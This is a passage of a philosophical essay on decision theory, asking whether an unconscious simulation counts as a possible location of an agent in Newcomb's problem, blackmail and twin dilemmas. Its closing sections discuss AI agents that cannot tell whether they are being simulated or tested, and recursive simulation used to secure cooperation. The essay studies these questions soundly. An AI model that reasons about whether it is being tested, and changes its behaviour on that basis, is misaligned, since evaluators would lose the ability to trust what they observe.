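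The two accounts of evidence may be suited to different purposes. Suppose a man wonders after dinner whether he is sober enough to drive. If he is sober, he can know it, even though he might feel just as sure after a bottle of wine. Yet "drive if you feel sober" is a bad rule, because drunk people who feel sober will follow it too. Chalmers's account seems right about what the original can know. The other account is better suited to judging a rule for choosing, because the simulation will also follow the rule.

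### When an agent may be certain

Even if the original knows that it is conscious, it cannot conclude that it is not the simulation without also knowing that the simulation is not conscious, and it cannot learn that by introspection. Two cases from Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) help to show why. In both, all the observers I could be have experiences just like mine. In Case A, I know that none of them is a simulation. In Case B, one of them is a simulation and the other 999 are not. If I can be certain in Case A that I am not a simulation, it seems that I should be almost certain in Case B.

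Adlam replies that "I am certain that I am not a simulation" can mean either that I am one of the unsimulated observers or that my experiences are incompatible with being a simulation. The second claim is false in Case B, however many unsimulated observers there are. In Case A, Adlam thinks my certainty plausibly has to depend on that claim. If a simulation could have my experiences, it could also have any evidence they give me, so that evidence could not reliably show that nobody like me is simulated.

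An agent who knows that the predictor's simulation is unconscious meets this standard easily. The simulation has no experiences, so an agent that has any cannot be the simulation. But Adlam points out that one can assess this incompatibility impersonally, using theories about which experiences simulations can have. The agent can therefore be no more certain that it is not the simulation than it is of its theory of consciousness.

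Suppose the theory is wrong and the simulation is conscious. The simulated agent looks at the boxes, attends to its experience and correctly concludes "I am conscious". It then combines this with the theory's claim that the simulation is not conscious, and wrongly concludes that it is the original. More careful introspection would not reveal the mistake. Introspection also cannot lower f, the agent's credence that the simulation is conscious with matching experiences, to the very low level at which a causal reasoner should take both boxes.

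Adlam would also question how the agent gets from f to c. If I wake without knowing the time, a physical process determined when I woke, and my credences about the time can reflect what I know about that process. No physical process places a person in the original rather than in a conscious simulation with the same experiences. Adlam argues that no particular division of credence is rationally required in such cases. When the observers bet, their credences only express how much each observer's winnings matter to them. A person could then accept that the simulation is conscious but give no credence to being it, without being irrational.

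This would mean the causal argument is no longer compulsory, since it requires c to be above 1/1001. It matters less when one compares rules for both deliberators to follow. Both want the original to have the money, and Adlam assumes that subjectively identical observers will all adopt the same approach. Whatever credence either has about who it is, the original gets $1,000,000 if both take one box and $1,000 if both take two.

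### The rule at the boxes

Suppose that an agent follows the rule "if I am conscious, take both boxes; otherwise take one". The idea is that the unconscious simulation will take one box, the predictor will put in the million, and the conscious original will collect everything. This is what happens instead:

1. The predictor scans the agent and runs the simulation.
2. The simulation checks whether it is conscious, and the check gives the answer it would give in the original, which is yes.
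3. The simulation takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The original checks whether it is conscious, correctly answers yes, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

| Rule | Simulation takes | Original takes | Original receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both if conscious, otherwise one (as intended) | One box | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| Both if conscious, otherwise one (as it runs) | Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 |
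| Always one | One box | One box | $1,000,000 |

For the rule to work as intended, the simulation's lack of experience would have to change the result of its check. Let d be the probability that it does, so that the simulation takes one box. The rule then gives the original an average of

$1,000 + d × $1,000,000.

This is more than the million from always taking one box only if d is above 0.999, meaning that the simulation differs from the original in more than 999 runs out of 1,000. The predictor would then be wrong about nearly everyone who used the rule.

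A causal theorist can accept all this and still defend the original. The original correctly believed that it was not the simulation. The opaque box was already empty when the original reached it, so taking only that box would have left it with nothing. It did as well as it could by taking both. If there was a mistake, it occurred in the simulation, and on the experience view the simulation contained nobody who could have made it.

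This is a good defence of the act if experience counts as evidence, but a weaker one if evidence has to make a difference to reasoning. In that case, the original agent is no more justified in its conclusion than the simulation is, and its conclusion is true only by luck. CDT judges an act by the effects the agent has reason to expect, so a belief that is true by luck is not enough to justify taking both boxes.

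In either case, the reply does not justify having the rule. An agent who hears about the boxes before the scan can still change how it will reason, and the scan will pick up the change. Dropping the rule then causes the predictor to put in the million, so CDT recommends dropping it. The causal theorist has to say that it is rational to act on the belief at the boxes, but that before the scan it was rational to make sure one wouldn't. These claims are consistent, just as it can be rational to hand a friend the car keys before starting to drink, but they imply that a rule can be bad to have even when the belief it relies on is true and justified.

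### Minds that nobody runs

A thought experiment from online discussions of decision theory concerns the "l-zombie", or "logical zombie", a program that would compute a particular human being's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am", if anyone ran it. Nobody ever runs it, so there is no simulation and the l-zombie is not conscious. The essay that introduced the idea assumes, for the sake of argument, a world small enough that most possible human minds never exist and only those that do are conscious.

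If people in such a world may not use their own experience as evidence that they exist, they should conclude that they are almost certainly l-zombies, since nearly all possible minds are. The essayist finds this unacceptable and proposes that everyone should reason "I have experiences, so I exist". This conclusion is true whenever somebody consciously thinks it, though an l-zombie would get it wrong. The l-zombies' mistakes usually do no harm, because minds that nobody runs have no effect on the world.

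They can have an effect if a predictor works out what they would do. In the essay's example, a trustworthy predictor tells you that it has tossed a coin with only a 1/1000 chance of heads, and that the coin landed heads. You must now choose whether it creates a friendly AI, one that would be good for humanity, or destroys humanity. Before the toss, it predicted what you would choose if the coin landed heads. Had it landed tails, the predictor would have done the opposite of what it predicted you would choose. (It would also have destroyed humanity if it could not make a confident prediction.)

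| What you choose on hearing "heads" | Coin lands heads (1 in 1,000) | Coin lands tails (999 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Create the friendly AI | Friendly AI | Humanity destroyed |
| Destroy humanity | Humanity destroyed | Friendly AI |

Humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving if you are the kind of person who would choose to create the AI, and a 99.9% chance if you are the kind who would choose destruction. Anyone who expected to face this choice would therefore want to become someone who chooses destruction. But if you treat your experience of hearing "heads" as evidence, you know which case you are in, and creating the AI is obviously better.

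The essayist once thought that the only reason to choose destruction was that one would have wanted beforehand to become a person who chooses it. In a variant of the case, the predictor tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned Alpha Centauri purple on tails. Everybody has always known that Alpha Centauri is not purple, so nobody ever had a motive to become such a person. The essayist used to conclude that one should therefore create the AI, but came to think that destruction is probably right here too. If the coin had landed tails, the mind that hears "heads" would be an l-zombie, and its choice would still have decided what the predictor did. That mind would also reason, mistakenly, "I think, therefore I am, therefore the coin landed heads", so the choice should not depend on this reasoning.

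The essayist says you may believe that you exist and that the coin landed heads, but you should not act on this belief when the choice of a mind that is never run has effects. Your feelings, however, should follow the belief. On this view, you should choose destruction and be deeply sad about it, because if anyone is there to feel anything, humanity is about to end.

Some readers doubted that an l-zombie could have any effect. One objected that a program has to run before it can do anything, and then it is no longer an l-zombie. The essayist answered that a predictor could forecast somebody's choice from their published comments. The objectors replied with the example of a programmer who claims to have no JavaScript interpreter, only a tool that works out what any JavaScript program would output if someone ran it, which is plainly an interpreter. The example works well against a predictor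 who reconstructs every step of a deliberation, but a less detailed method may be enough to forecast one choice.

Another objection was that an l-zombie never wrongly thinks "I exist", because a program that nobody runs thinks nothing. This seems correct, and it resembles Chalmers's claim that a zombie's belief may be empty. The objection makes the essay's advice about belief easier to accept, because no l-zombie is then mistaken about existing. It doesn't affect the advice about action, because the predictor needs to know only what the program would output.

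The advice to ignore the evidence of your own experience is much harder to follow in the coin case than in Newcomb's problem. If the original in Newcomb's problem ignores that it is conscious and takes one box, it gives up $1,000, but the simulation actually ran and its choice determined what is in the box. In the coin case, following the advice means destroying everyone in the only world that exists, for the sake of what would have happened if the coin had landed tails. So one can reject the rule "if conscious, take both boxes" without accepting that anyone should choose destruction.

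## Whether a model must be a location to matter to the decision

In the coin case, a mind's choice determined what the predictor did even though nobody ran that mind. If that is possible, a model might matter to a decision even though the agent could never be the model. This position falls between the experience view and the algorithm view. Someone who holds it can agree that an unconscious simulation is not one of the agent's possible locations, and still take one box because the simulation's output depends on how the agent chooses.

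The position is clearest when the predictor runs no simulation and instead proves that the agent will take one box. The agent is quite sure it is not a proof. But if its reasoning led it to take two boxes, there would be no such proof, and the predictor would have left the opaque box empty. So the contents of the box depend on the outcome of the agent's reasoning, although the reasoning has no causal effect on them.

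*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) distinguishes this route to one-boxing from the one through simulation. An agent that might be the simulation influences either the prediction or its own physical act, depending on which of the two deliberators it is. An agent that reasons from dependence treats its decision as influencing both. If the model is perfectly accurate, the gain from one-boxing is therefore $499,500 for the first agent and $999,000 for the second.

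### Theories that leave consciousness out

EDT requires only a correlation between the choice and the prediction, so an agent following it takes one box whether an accurate predictor emulated a brain, wrote a proof or looked up bowling scores. But the agent also acts on correlations that most people think it should ignore. In a standard example, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives nearly all of them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An agent following EDT avoids smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion, much as Nozick's son avoided academia because it would be evidence of a gene.

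FDT is meant to respond to the predictor and ignore the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. Two calculators working out the same sum are an example, even if they were built by species that never met. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, because buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the one in Tokyo. An FDT agent imagines its decision function returning each answer, and changes everything that depends on that output while holding the rest fixed. It therefore treats the predictor's forecast as varying with its answer and the lesion as fixed.

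With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the agent compares an expected $990,000 for taking one box with $11,000 for taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's model to be a mental picture, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and they take no position on what kind of thing a computation is. Notes on scratch paper have no experiences, so the argument cannot require the model to have any.

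They also offer a test that a causal theorist can accept. Suppose a CDT agent can bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, and can separately bind herself not to smoke. She would gladly accept the first offer, because it makes the million more likely, and refuse the second, because it does nothing for her health. So even CDT distinguishes the two cases when the agent can commit early enough, and FDT makes the same distinction at the moment of choice.

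Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed before FDT existed, has the agent choose a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every observation it might make. The agent scores each policy as a whole, including the outcomes that its observations have ruled out. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has only one observation to plan for, a transparent box and an opaque one. With a perfect predictor, taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. The predictor's method matters only insofar as it changes these amounts.

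*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) reaches a similar result for agents with copies. Armstrong argues that probability is the wrong tool for asking which copy one is. His anthropic decision theory (ADT) uses the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, what the agent values, and the links between the copies' decisions. A link is a restriction on the decisions that two agents could jointly reach, and it is self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. For identical copies, the belief that they will decide alike is self-confirming. The belief that they will decide differently is not, because they act on it in the same way. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming link with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given the link.

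For the original and a faithful simulation, the link leaves two joint outcomes, worth $1,000,000 and $1,000. The link holds as long as the program goes through the same steps. ADT requires nothing more, so it doesn't matter if an unconscious program cannot believe in the link. ADT fits a proof less well, because a proof is not an agent and makes no decision. Armstrong describes ADT as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT, so a follower of ADT could use either of those when the predictor runs no simulation.

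Consciousness can still matter to a decision because of what the agent values. An altruist cares who else can be better or worse off, so Armstrong has to stipulate that an unconscious machine offers the bets in his examples, which lets altruists ignore its losses. In Newcomb's problem, whether the simulation is conscious doesn't affect an altruist's decision in this way, because the simulation receives no money whichever way it chooses.

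CDT is therefore the only theory here whose advice about the opaque box depends on whether the agent could be the model. It gives the agent a reason to take one box only if the agent might be the simulation. When both boxes are transparent, EDT's advice depends on this too. Suppose the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, will leave the $1,000 behind. An EDT agent that sees the million and knows it isn't a simulation takes both boxes, because doing so is no longer evidence that the million is missing. But if it might be a simulation that the predictor has shown two full boxes, what it sees doesn't settle what is in the real box, so taking both is again evidence that the million isn't there. FDT and UDT recommend taking one box whether or not the agent could be the simulation.

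### Schwarz's case against functional decision theory

Dependence without location can replace the argument from simulation only if the dependence makes sense. Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, doubts that it does, and in *On Functional Decision Theory* he objects first to the suppositions involved. If the agent's function returns "two boxes", then "the function returns one box" is a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows. It would follow that the box contains a million, but also that it contains nothing, or that it contains a round square.

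Yudkowsky and Soares call this difficulty technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also needs to know only how this predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's own decision did, which is much less than a general theory. Schwarz himself suggests avoiding the problem by supposing "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". This supposition is possible because there could be agents of both kinds. For Newcomb's problem, it seems to preserve what the middle position needs, because the predictor responds to the kind of agent it is facing. This approach would still need a rule for which other facts should change along with the agent's kind, or the problem with the lesion will return.

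Schwarz's second objection is to the claim that FDT agents end up richer. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, he describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in the original problem, but the demon puts in the million only if it has worked out that the agent would take both boxes in the original. Everyone sensibly takes both boxes in the Revenge. People committed to one-boxing in the original leave with $1,000, while committed two-boxers leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no way to say which commitment earns more without knowing which demon is more common.

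A reader answered that cases like Newcomb's problem are common in ordinary life, while cases like the Revenge almost never occur. People constantly decide whether to trust one another by judging what the other would do, and they reward those who would not take advantage. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so the money alone doesn't measure what they get. The two cases also differ in that the contents of the opaque box depend on the agent's present choice in Newcomb's problem, but on what it would do in some other problem in the Revenge. This difference will persuade only someone who already thinks that the contents of a box can depend on a choice that has no causal effect on them, which is the point in dispute.

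Blackmail is a harder case. Donald has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and he can buy the blackmailer's silence for $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay and rarely blackmails anyone else. According to Schwarz, FDT advises Donald not to pay, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because Donald is already being blackmailed and not being blackmailed isn't among his options.

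The numbers matter more here than Schwarz allows. Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and mistakenly threatens a fraction e of those who would refuse. Being a payer then costs $1, and being a refuser costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is the better policy only if e is below one in a million. The disagreement remains if the blackmailer is that accurate, but if it mistakenly threatens one in a hundred refusers, FDT also recommends paying.

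Someone defending FDT asked how Donald knows that he is the real Donald. The defender argued that the story could equally describe the hypothetical Donald whose reaction the blackmailer is considering. If Donald refuses, he is probably that hypothetical person and has just spared the real Donald from blackmail. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

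This exchange brings back the question of location, which FDT was supposed to make unnecessary, and *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that the question is unavoidable. If the predictor simulates nobody, someone already facing a threat can make sense of refusing only by accepting a claim about what exists. He could hold that other branches of reality are also real and his refusal helps people there, that his refusal makes his own situation impossible, or that he might be the abstract computation and not the man. The essay treats such claims sympathetically and objects only that FDT's defenders leave them unstated. Wei Dai commented that his first account of UDT was open about this, since it described the decision-maker as a program that cared about what happens in other programs and in mathematical structures, whether or not those exist physically.

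An agent facing an opaque box in Newcomb's problem needs none of these claims. Whichever option it imagines taking, it still has two boxes in front of it, and only the hidden contents differ. It can be certain that it is real, conscious and not the predictor's model, and FDT will still recommend taking one box. In the blackmail case, Donald has to give weight to a world in which the threat he has just received never arrives. The middle position is therefore much easier to hold in Newcomb's problem than in blackmail.

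### Taylor's theorem

CDT and the choice of a whole policy are closely related if the agent counts its possible locations in a particular way. Jessica Taylor proved this in a forum post, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). SIA is the self-indication assumption, which here means that an agent's credence in being at a decision point is proportional to how many times it should expect to be there.

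A memoryless Cartesian environment is a world that moves from state to state until it reaches an end state, where the agent receives some utility. At each earlier state, the agent makes an observation and acts without remembering anything from before. Its policy therefore sets the probability of each action based only on the current observation. The environment is "Cartesian" because it separates the agent from the rest of the world, so the policy can affect what happens only at the points where the agent acts.

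For a given policy, let F(s) be the expected number of visits to state s. Let Q(s, a) be the expected final utility of taking action a at s and then following the policy. An agent that makes an observation shared by several states has credence in each proportional to F(s). CDT with these credences approves of a policy if every action that the policy might take maximises the sum, over those states, of

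F(s) × Q(s, a).

Taylor's theorem is that the best policy always passes this test. To see why, take any policy and make it choose action b slightly more often, and action a slightly less often, after a certain observation. If the shift in probability is a small amount ε, expected utility changes by approximately

ε × the sum of F(s) × [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

over the states with that observation. The sum is exactly what CDT looks at when it compares b with a. If CDT preferred b, a small shift towards b would improve the policy, so the policy could not have been the best one.

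In Newcomb's problem, Taylor treats the predictor's simulation as a copy of the agent. There are then two decision points, one simulated and one real, and they look the same from the inside. Let p be the probability that the policy takes one box. The original's expected winnings are

$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p) = $1,000 + $999,000 × p,

which is highest when p is 1. The best policy is to take one box for certain, and it is worth $1,000,000. CDT reaches the same answer from inside the problem. The agent visits each point once, so each gets a credence of one half, and one-boxing gains the same $499,500 as in Neal's calculation, whatever p is. Only the policy of always taking one box passes.

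Suppose the agent drops the simulated point because nothing there is conscious. It then assigns all its credence to the real point, where one-boxing loses $1,000, so under CDT it takes both boxes. But the predictor's computer runs the same reasoning whether or not the agent counts the simulation as a location. The simulation therefore also takes both boxes, and the real agent gets $1,000. The theorem no longer applies, because the policy also affects the outcome through the simulation, which the agent has left off its list of decision points.

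The proof does not depend on consciousness. A decision point is anywhere the policy is consulted, whether or not the run is conscious. This helps the algorithm view, because it identifies the locations an agent should count if it wants CDT to agree with the best policy. But it gives a defender of the experience view no reason to believe that anyone could *be* at the simulated point. They can accept that the theorem shows which weights lead to a good outcome and still deny that those weights describe where the agent might be.

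The theorem also holds in only one direction, since a policy can pass the test without being the best. In Neal's example, the predictor follows the majority of three simulations. If p is zero, the other two simulations never disagree, so no single simulated choice can fill the box, and taking both boxes for $1,000 is acceptable under CDT. The best policy, which takes one box with a probability of about 0.99983 and earns about $1,000,000, also passes, as the theorem requires. But CDT alone gives the agent no way to move from the first policy to the second. Taylor compares this to a game among partners with a shared goal, where everyone may be doing their best given what the others do and the group still does badly.

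### Writing dependence as location

The result predates the post. Cooper and colleagues trace it to the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, who proved it in 1997 for cases in which all the dependence comes from exact copies. Cooper and colleagues ask how far the method extends when nobody is running a copy of anyone.

They first consider a predictor who is right 75% of the time. One can model this predictor as tossing a coin, filling the box at random on heads and simulating the agent on tails. One-boxers then average $750,000 and two-boxers $251,000. There are on average 1.5 deciders, of which 0.5 are simulated, so the self-indication assumption gives the agent a one-third credence that it is simulated. The causal gain from taking one box is ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $332,667. Multiplied by 1.5 deciders, this is exactly the $499,000 by which one-boxers do better. The calculation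 gives the same result even if the actual predictor used neither a coin nor a simulation.

Their main example is stranger. Dorothea and her twin Theodora must each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora has taken a drug that makes her forget, so she decides twice, and both times she must stay silent to count as cooperating. The twins reason alike but not identically. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

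1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This probability would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea and copied what most of them did five times out of six. Over two occasions, that makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. If Dorothea has a credence of 6/7 that she is being simulated in her sister's head, CDT permits cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy.

Theodora is not actually simulating anyone, and Dorothea knows which prisoner she is. A credence of 6/7 also isn't the only one that works. Cooper and colleagues point out that one can always add a simulation whose output Theodora ignores. With four simulations per occasion, Dorothea's credence of being simulated rises to 8/9, and CDT approves of exactly the same policies. These numbers look much more like a measure of how strongly Theodora's choice depends on Dorothea's than like beliefs about where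 Dorothea is. If they were beliefs, it should matter which of them is right. This favours the middle position, since one can describe any such dependence in terms of location, but the description adds no fact about where anybody is.

Cooper and colleagues also describe what goes wrong when an agent takes location literally. In an ordinary twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose the twins wear shoes of different colours. Each can look down and see which twin she is, so neither thinks she might be the other, and according to CDT both should defect. Yet the shoes don't affect how they reason, and both would do better if both cooperated. On the experience view, consciousness plays the same role in Newcomb's problem as the shoes do here. The original can tell from it which deliberator it is, but the connection between the two decisions is unchanged.

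The translation into locations works when the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, but it can fail when that behaviour jumps. For example, a predictor might fill the box only for agents that are certain to one-box, and not for those that are 99.9% likely to. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with jumps, no reasonable way of assigning credence to locations will make CDT approve of the best policy, so dependence is the more general notion. An assignment is reasonable, roughly, if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being somewhere that could not arise.

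### One simulation and many originals

One case in the debate about taking consciousness as an input had a single simulation forecasting a million clones. The critic replied that Taylor's theorem guarantees the right balance between the small chance of being the simulation and how much the simulation controls. The reply is correct for some agents, depending on what they value.

Assume for now that the simulation is conscious, or that the agent counts it as a possible location anyway. With N originals, the agent's credence that it is the simulation is 1/(N + 1). If the agent values the total winnings, its expected gain from one-boxing is, as before, $999,000 × N/(N + 1), which is positive for every N.

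An agent that cares about only one original's winnings gets a different answer, and it matters which original it cares about. Suppose each original values its own payoff, and the simulation values the payoff of some one original. The agent then gains only $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and still loses $1,000 if it is an original, so the expected gain is

[$1,000,000 − N × $1,000] / (N + 1),

which is positive only if N is below 1,000. But suppose instead that everyone, simulation included, values the winnings of the same person, say the seventh original, and that none of them knows who they are. An original who isn't the seventh loses nothing that it cares about by taking one box. The expected gain is $999,000/(N + 1), which is small for large N but never negative.

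| Number of originals | Values the total | Each original values its own payoff | All value the same original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $499,500 | $499,500 | $499,500 |
| 1,000 | $998,002 | $0 | $998 |
| 1,000,000 | $998,999 | −$999 | $1 |

Taylor's theorem covers the first and last of these agents, because it assumes a single measure of how good the final outcome is, whoever is judging. Multiplying their gains by the N + 1 deliberators gives the full advantage of the one-boxing policy, which is N × $999,000 for the total and $999,000 for the seventh original. When each original values its own payoff, there is no shared measure, so the critic's guarantee no longer holds. With more than 1,000 originals, CDT then recommends both boxes even to an agent that fully accepts it might be the simulation. The simulation reasons the same way and takes both, so every original gets $1,000 when each could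 have had $1,000,000.

Armstrong found the same sensitivity to values in the Sleeping Beauty problem, without using any credence about location. Researchers toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads, or twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. Each time she wakes, they offer her a coupon that pays £1 on tails. If she cares about her total winnings, buying at a price of £x is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x, so she should pay up to £2/3. If she cares about the average per waking, with the same coin and evidence, buying is worth ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x, so she should pay up to £1/2.

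With the boxes, though, ADT recommends one-boxing to all the agents in the table, for any N. Because their decisions are linked, either every original receives $1,000,000 or every original receives $1,000, and nobody who values any original's winnings prefers the second. EDT and FDT also recommend one-boxing, whether or not the simulation is conscious. A causal reasoner who holds the experience view and is sure the simulation is unconscious assigns zero credence to being the simulation, for every N. It therefore takes both boxes even if it values the total winnings, which costs a million originals $999 billion altogether.

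## What the two views imply for an AI agent that reasons about a predictor's models

A human facing Newcomb's boxes has reason to doubt that anyone could simulate her exactly. An AI agent on an ordinary computer has much less. Neal points out that digital computers let people copy their state, despite the quantum effects in the hardware. If the agent also deliberates in an artificial environment, with no camera or other feed from outside, the predictor can give a copy the same inputs on a faster machine. The predictor then has a perfect forecast before the original gets to the boxes. (If the program draws random numbers, the copy needs the same ones.)

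Neal says an AI's problem is different from a human's, and that it isn't clear the two have the same answer. One difficulty is whether an AI and its duplicate, running on two computers in identical artificial environments, are two conscious beings or only one. If they are two, we must decide whether a single computer that performs every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, also produces two conscious beings. Counting them as one raises the question of whether a barely perceptible change of colour in one environment would be enough to make a second.

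Neal asks whether it matters if an unconscious simulation can be one of an agent's locations. It seems not to matter for an exact copy and a single choice of boxes, because one-boxing is better on either view whenever the opaque prize is above $1,000. Only the size of the expected gain differs. Whether the AI is conscious at all matters much more.

### Simulations inside simulations

Exact copying also lets AI agents put each other in doubt about where they are. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) use this doubt to get two agents to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. A hypothetical device reads both agents' source code, simulates their game and shows them the result before they play. With this device alone, the agents still defect, because agents that have just watched a simulation know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they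 do next.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated agents the same device, so that agents at every level request a simulation to watch before acting. To end the chain, the device rejects each request with a small probability, such as 1%. The agents at the bottom act without seeing a simulation. The agents one level up watch them and then act, and the results pass upwards until the real agents have seen every game below theirs. Only the real agents' choices have payoffs, and the simulated agents care only about those payoffs.

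Suppose both agents cooperate as long as every game below shows cooperation, and defect otherwise. Mutual cooperation pays each agent 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. An agent that has seen only cooperation gains 1 by defecting if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above it will see the defection and defect too, and the real agent will get 0 instead of 1. Let p be the probability that the device agrees to run a simulation. The agent's credence that it is simulated is also p, so cooperating is better when

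p × 1 > (1 − p) × 1,

which means when p is above one half. With a 1% chance of refusal, an agent that defects gains 0.01 in expectation and loses 0.99.

The credence comes from a more general formula. However many games an agent has seen below it, its credence in being n levels deep is

pⁿ(1 − p).

The agent is real only when n is zero, so if p is 0.99, it assigns a 1% probability to being real. It assigns 0.99% to being one level down, and its expected depth is 99 levels.

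In earlier examples, the credence depended on whether one used self-sampling or self-indication. Here most rules agree, because an agent that has to act knows how many games are below it, and at most one point in the chain has that number. One version of self-sampling, with a wider reference class, gives a different answer, but it also gives wrong answers in ordinary games. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a game lasts one round or two. Under this version, a player who finds itself in the first round would have to assign a probability of only one third to a second round.

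Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. The probability that exactly k games lie below the real one is pᵏ(1 − p), which is also the weight a player gives to the payoff k rounds ahead if it discounts by a factor of p each round. Any pair of strategies therefore yields the same average payoff in both settings.

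The arrangement also has the drawbacks of repeated games. When p is high enough, many unfair outcomes are stable too. For example, one agent could insist that the other accept being exploited whenever the number of games below is divisible by ten. A fixed limit on depth removes the benefit in the prisoner's dilemma. If the device never runs more than three levels, an agent that sees three games below it knows that it is real and defects. An agent that sees two can work this out, so it has no reason to cooperate either, and the same reasoning applies at each lower level.

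The reason to cooperate here is entirely causal, so it doesn't depend on one-boxing being right in Newcomb's problem. An agent's opponent might be watching the agent's choice in a simulation, but this gives the agent a reason to cooperate only if it accepts that it might be inside that simulation.

### Can an AI tell that it is not simulated?

Kovarik and colleagues consider the objection that consciousness cannot be simulated and that an agent can tell whether it is conscious. They add nothing new about humans, but they don't see how the objection could apply to AI agents. People understand how a computer runs an AI agent, and running the agent inside a simulation on the same computer seems to make no important difference. The agent receives information about its surroundings as a stream of bits, and a simulator can in principle supply an identical stream.

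They illustrate this with two donors, Alice and Bob, who will each give generously to a charity only if the other does. Each sends a program to a third party, Cecile, who is authorized to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. A program takes the list of donations from the simulations below it and returns a number. Cecile runs the chain and pays out what the top-level programs return. Unless her computer has a security flaw, neither program can detect whether its output will move any money. Her task would be much harder if the programs had to donate through the donors' online bank accounts, since she would need convincing replicas of the banks.

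This argument works well when the copy runs on similar hardware. The earlier comparison of theories of consciousness showed that such a copy is conscious if the original is, though this may not hold for machines that are in some sense alive. But a predictor doesn't have to use similar hardware or run the whole agent.

Kovarik and colleagues also make the bolder claim that even if advanced conscious AIs could always tell when they were in a simulation, simpler agents could not. People already test such agents in simulated settings that the agents cannot distinguish from real use, and these agents "would be justified in having self-locating uncertainty". Most don't reason about this uncertainty, but a programmer could write the reasoning into a rule-based agent. Kovarik and colleagues use "AI agent" to mean any decision-making system that a computer can run, including a short script.

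This is right on the algorithm view but hard to accept on the experience view. A script that multiplies payoffs by 0.99 uses the number as a person would use a credence, but it has no experience from which to ask "where am I?" The example shows that an unconscious program can carry out the reasoning and benefit from it, but the two views disagree about whether that gives the program a location.

### Four cases

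Suppose the AI follows CDT and, wherever it is, wants the original to get the money. The predictor either runs an exact copy on similar hardware or uses an unconscious shortcut. The shortcut might be a small program, like Omicron's, that runs only the AI's decision algorithm, or a proof.

| Case | Experience view | Algorithm view |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious AI, exact copy | Two locations; one box | Two locations; one box |
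| Conscious AI, unconscious shortcut | One location, the original; both boxes | One box if the shortcut runs the decision algorithm |
| Non-conscious AI, exact copy | No location anywhere | Two locations; one box |
| Non-conscious AI, unconscious shortcut | No location anywhere | One box if the shortcut runs the decision algorithm |

The two views agree when the predictor runs an exact copy of a conscious AI. They disagree when it models the AI with a small unconscious program, for the same reasons as with a human and a zombie simulation. But the AI may do worse than the human. A human who reads about the predictor's method will probably keep some doubt about whether her emulation is conscious, and at the usual stakes even a fraction of one per cent probability that it is conscious is enough to favour one-boxing. An AI that can inspect a few hundred lines of the predictor's code may have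 almost no doubt left, in which case it would take both boxes and find the opaque one empty.

On the algorithm view, it makes no difference whether the AI is conscious. If the predictor's shortcut is a proof, only the broadest version of the view still supports taking one box.

For a non-conscious AI, the experience view has a more basic problem than the predictor. The AI isn't located in the predictor's computer, because nobody is conscious there, but for the same reason it isn't located in the room with the boxes. Its credence in being the simulation and its credence in being the original are both zero, so the advantage of one-boxing comes to

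0 × $1,000,000 − 0 × $1,000 = $0.

The trouble remains when there is no predictor. If the AI weights the effects of each act by its credence in being where the act takes place, it has no reason to choose $1,000 over nothing. Yet a working AI does act in particular places. A trading program, for example, buys shares on one exchange and not another, and its owner wants it to choose the right shares.

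### What defenders of the experience view can say

The simplest answer is that the question of where one is doesn't arise for an unconscious machine. Such a machine is a tool, and the decision belongs to its designer, who is conscious and knows where she is. If she writes the program before the predictor copies it, her choice of program causes the prediction, so under CDT she should build a machine that takes one box. If she can still alter the deployed machine after the prediction, she should make it take both. This answer is consistent, and its advice about the trading program is sensible. But it offers no guidance to a machine that has to work out its own rule in a situation its designer never considered. It also implies that the right way to make the same choice could change as soon as the machine became conscious.

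A defender of the experience view could instead say that an unconscious AI is located wherever a machine is running it. The deployed AI then has a location, but so does an exact copy in the predictor's computer, since that computer is also running the AI. The defender would then hold something close to the algorithm view for unconscious agents while keeping the experience view for conscious ones.

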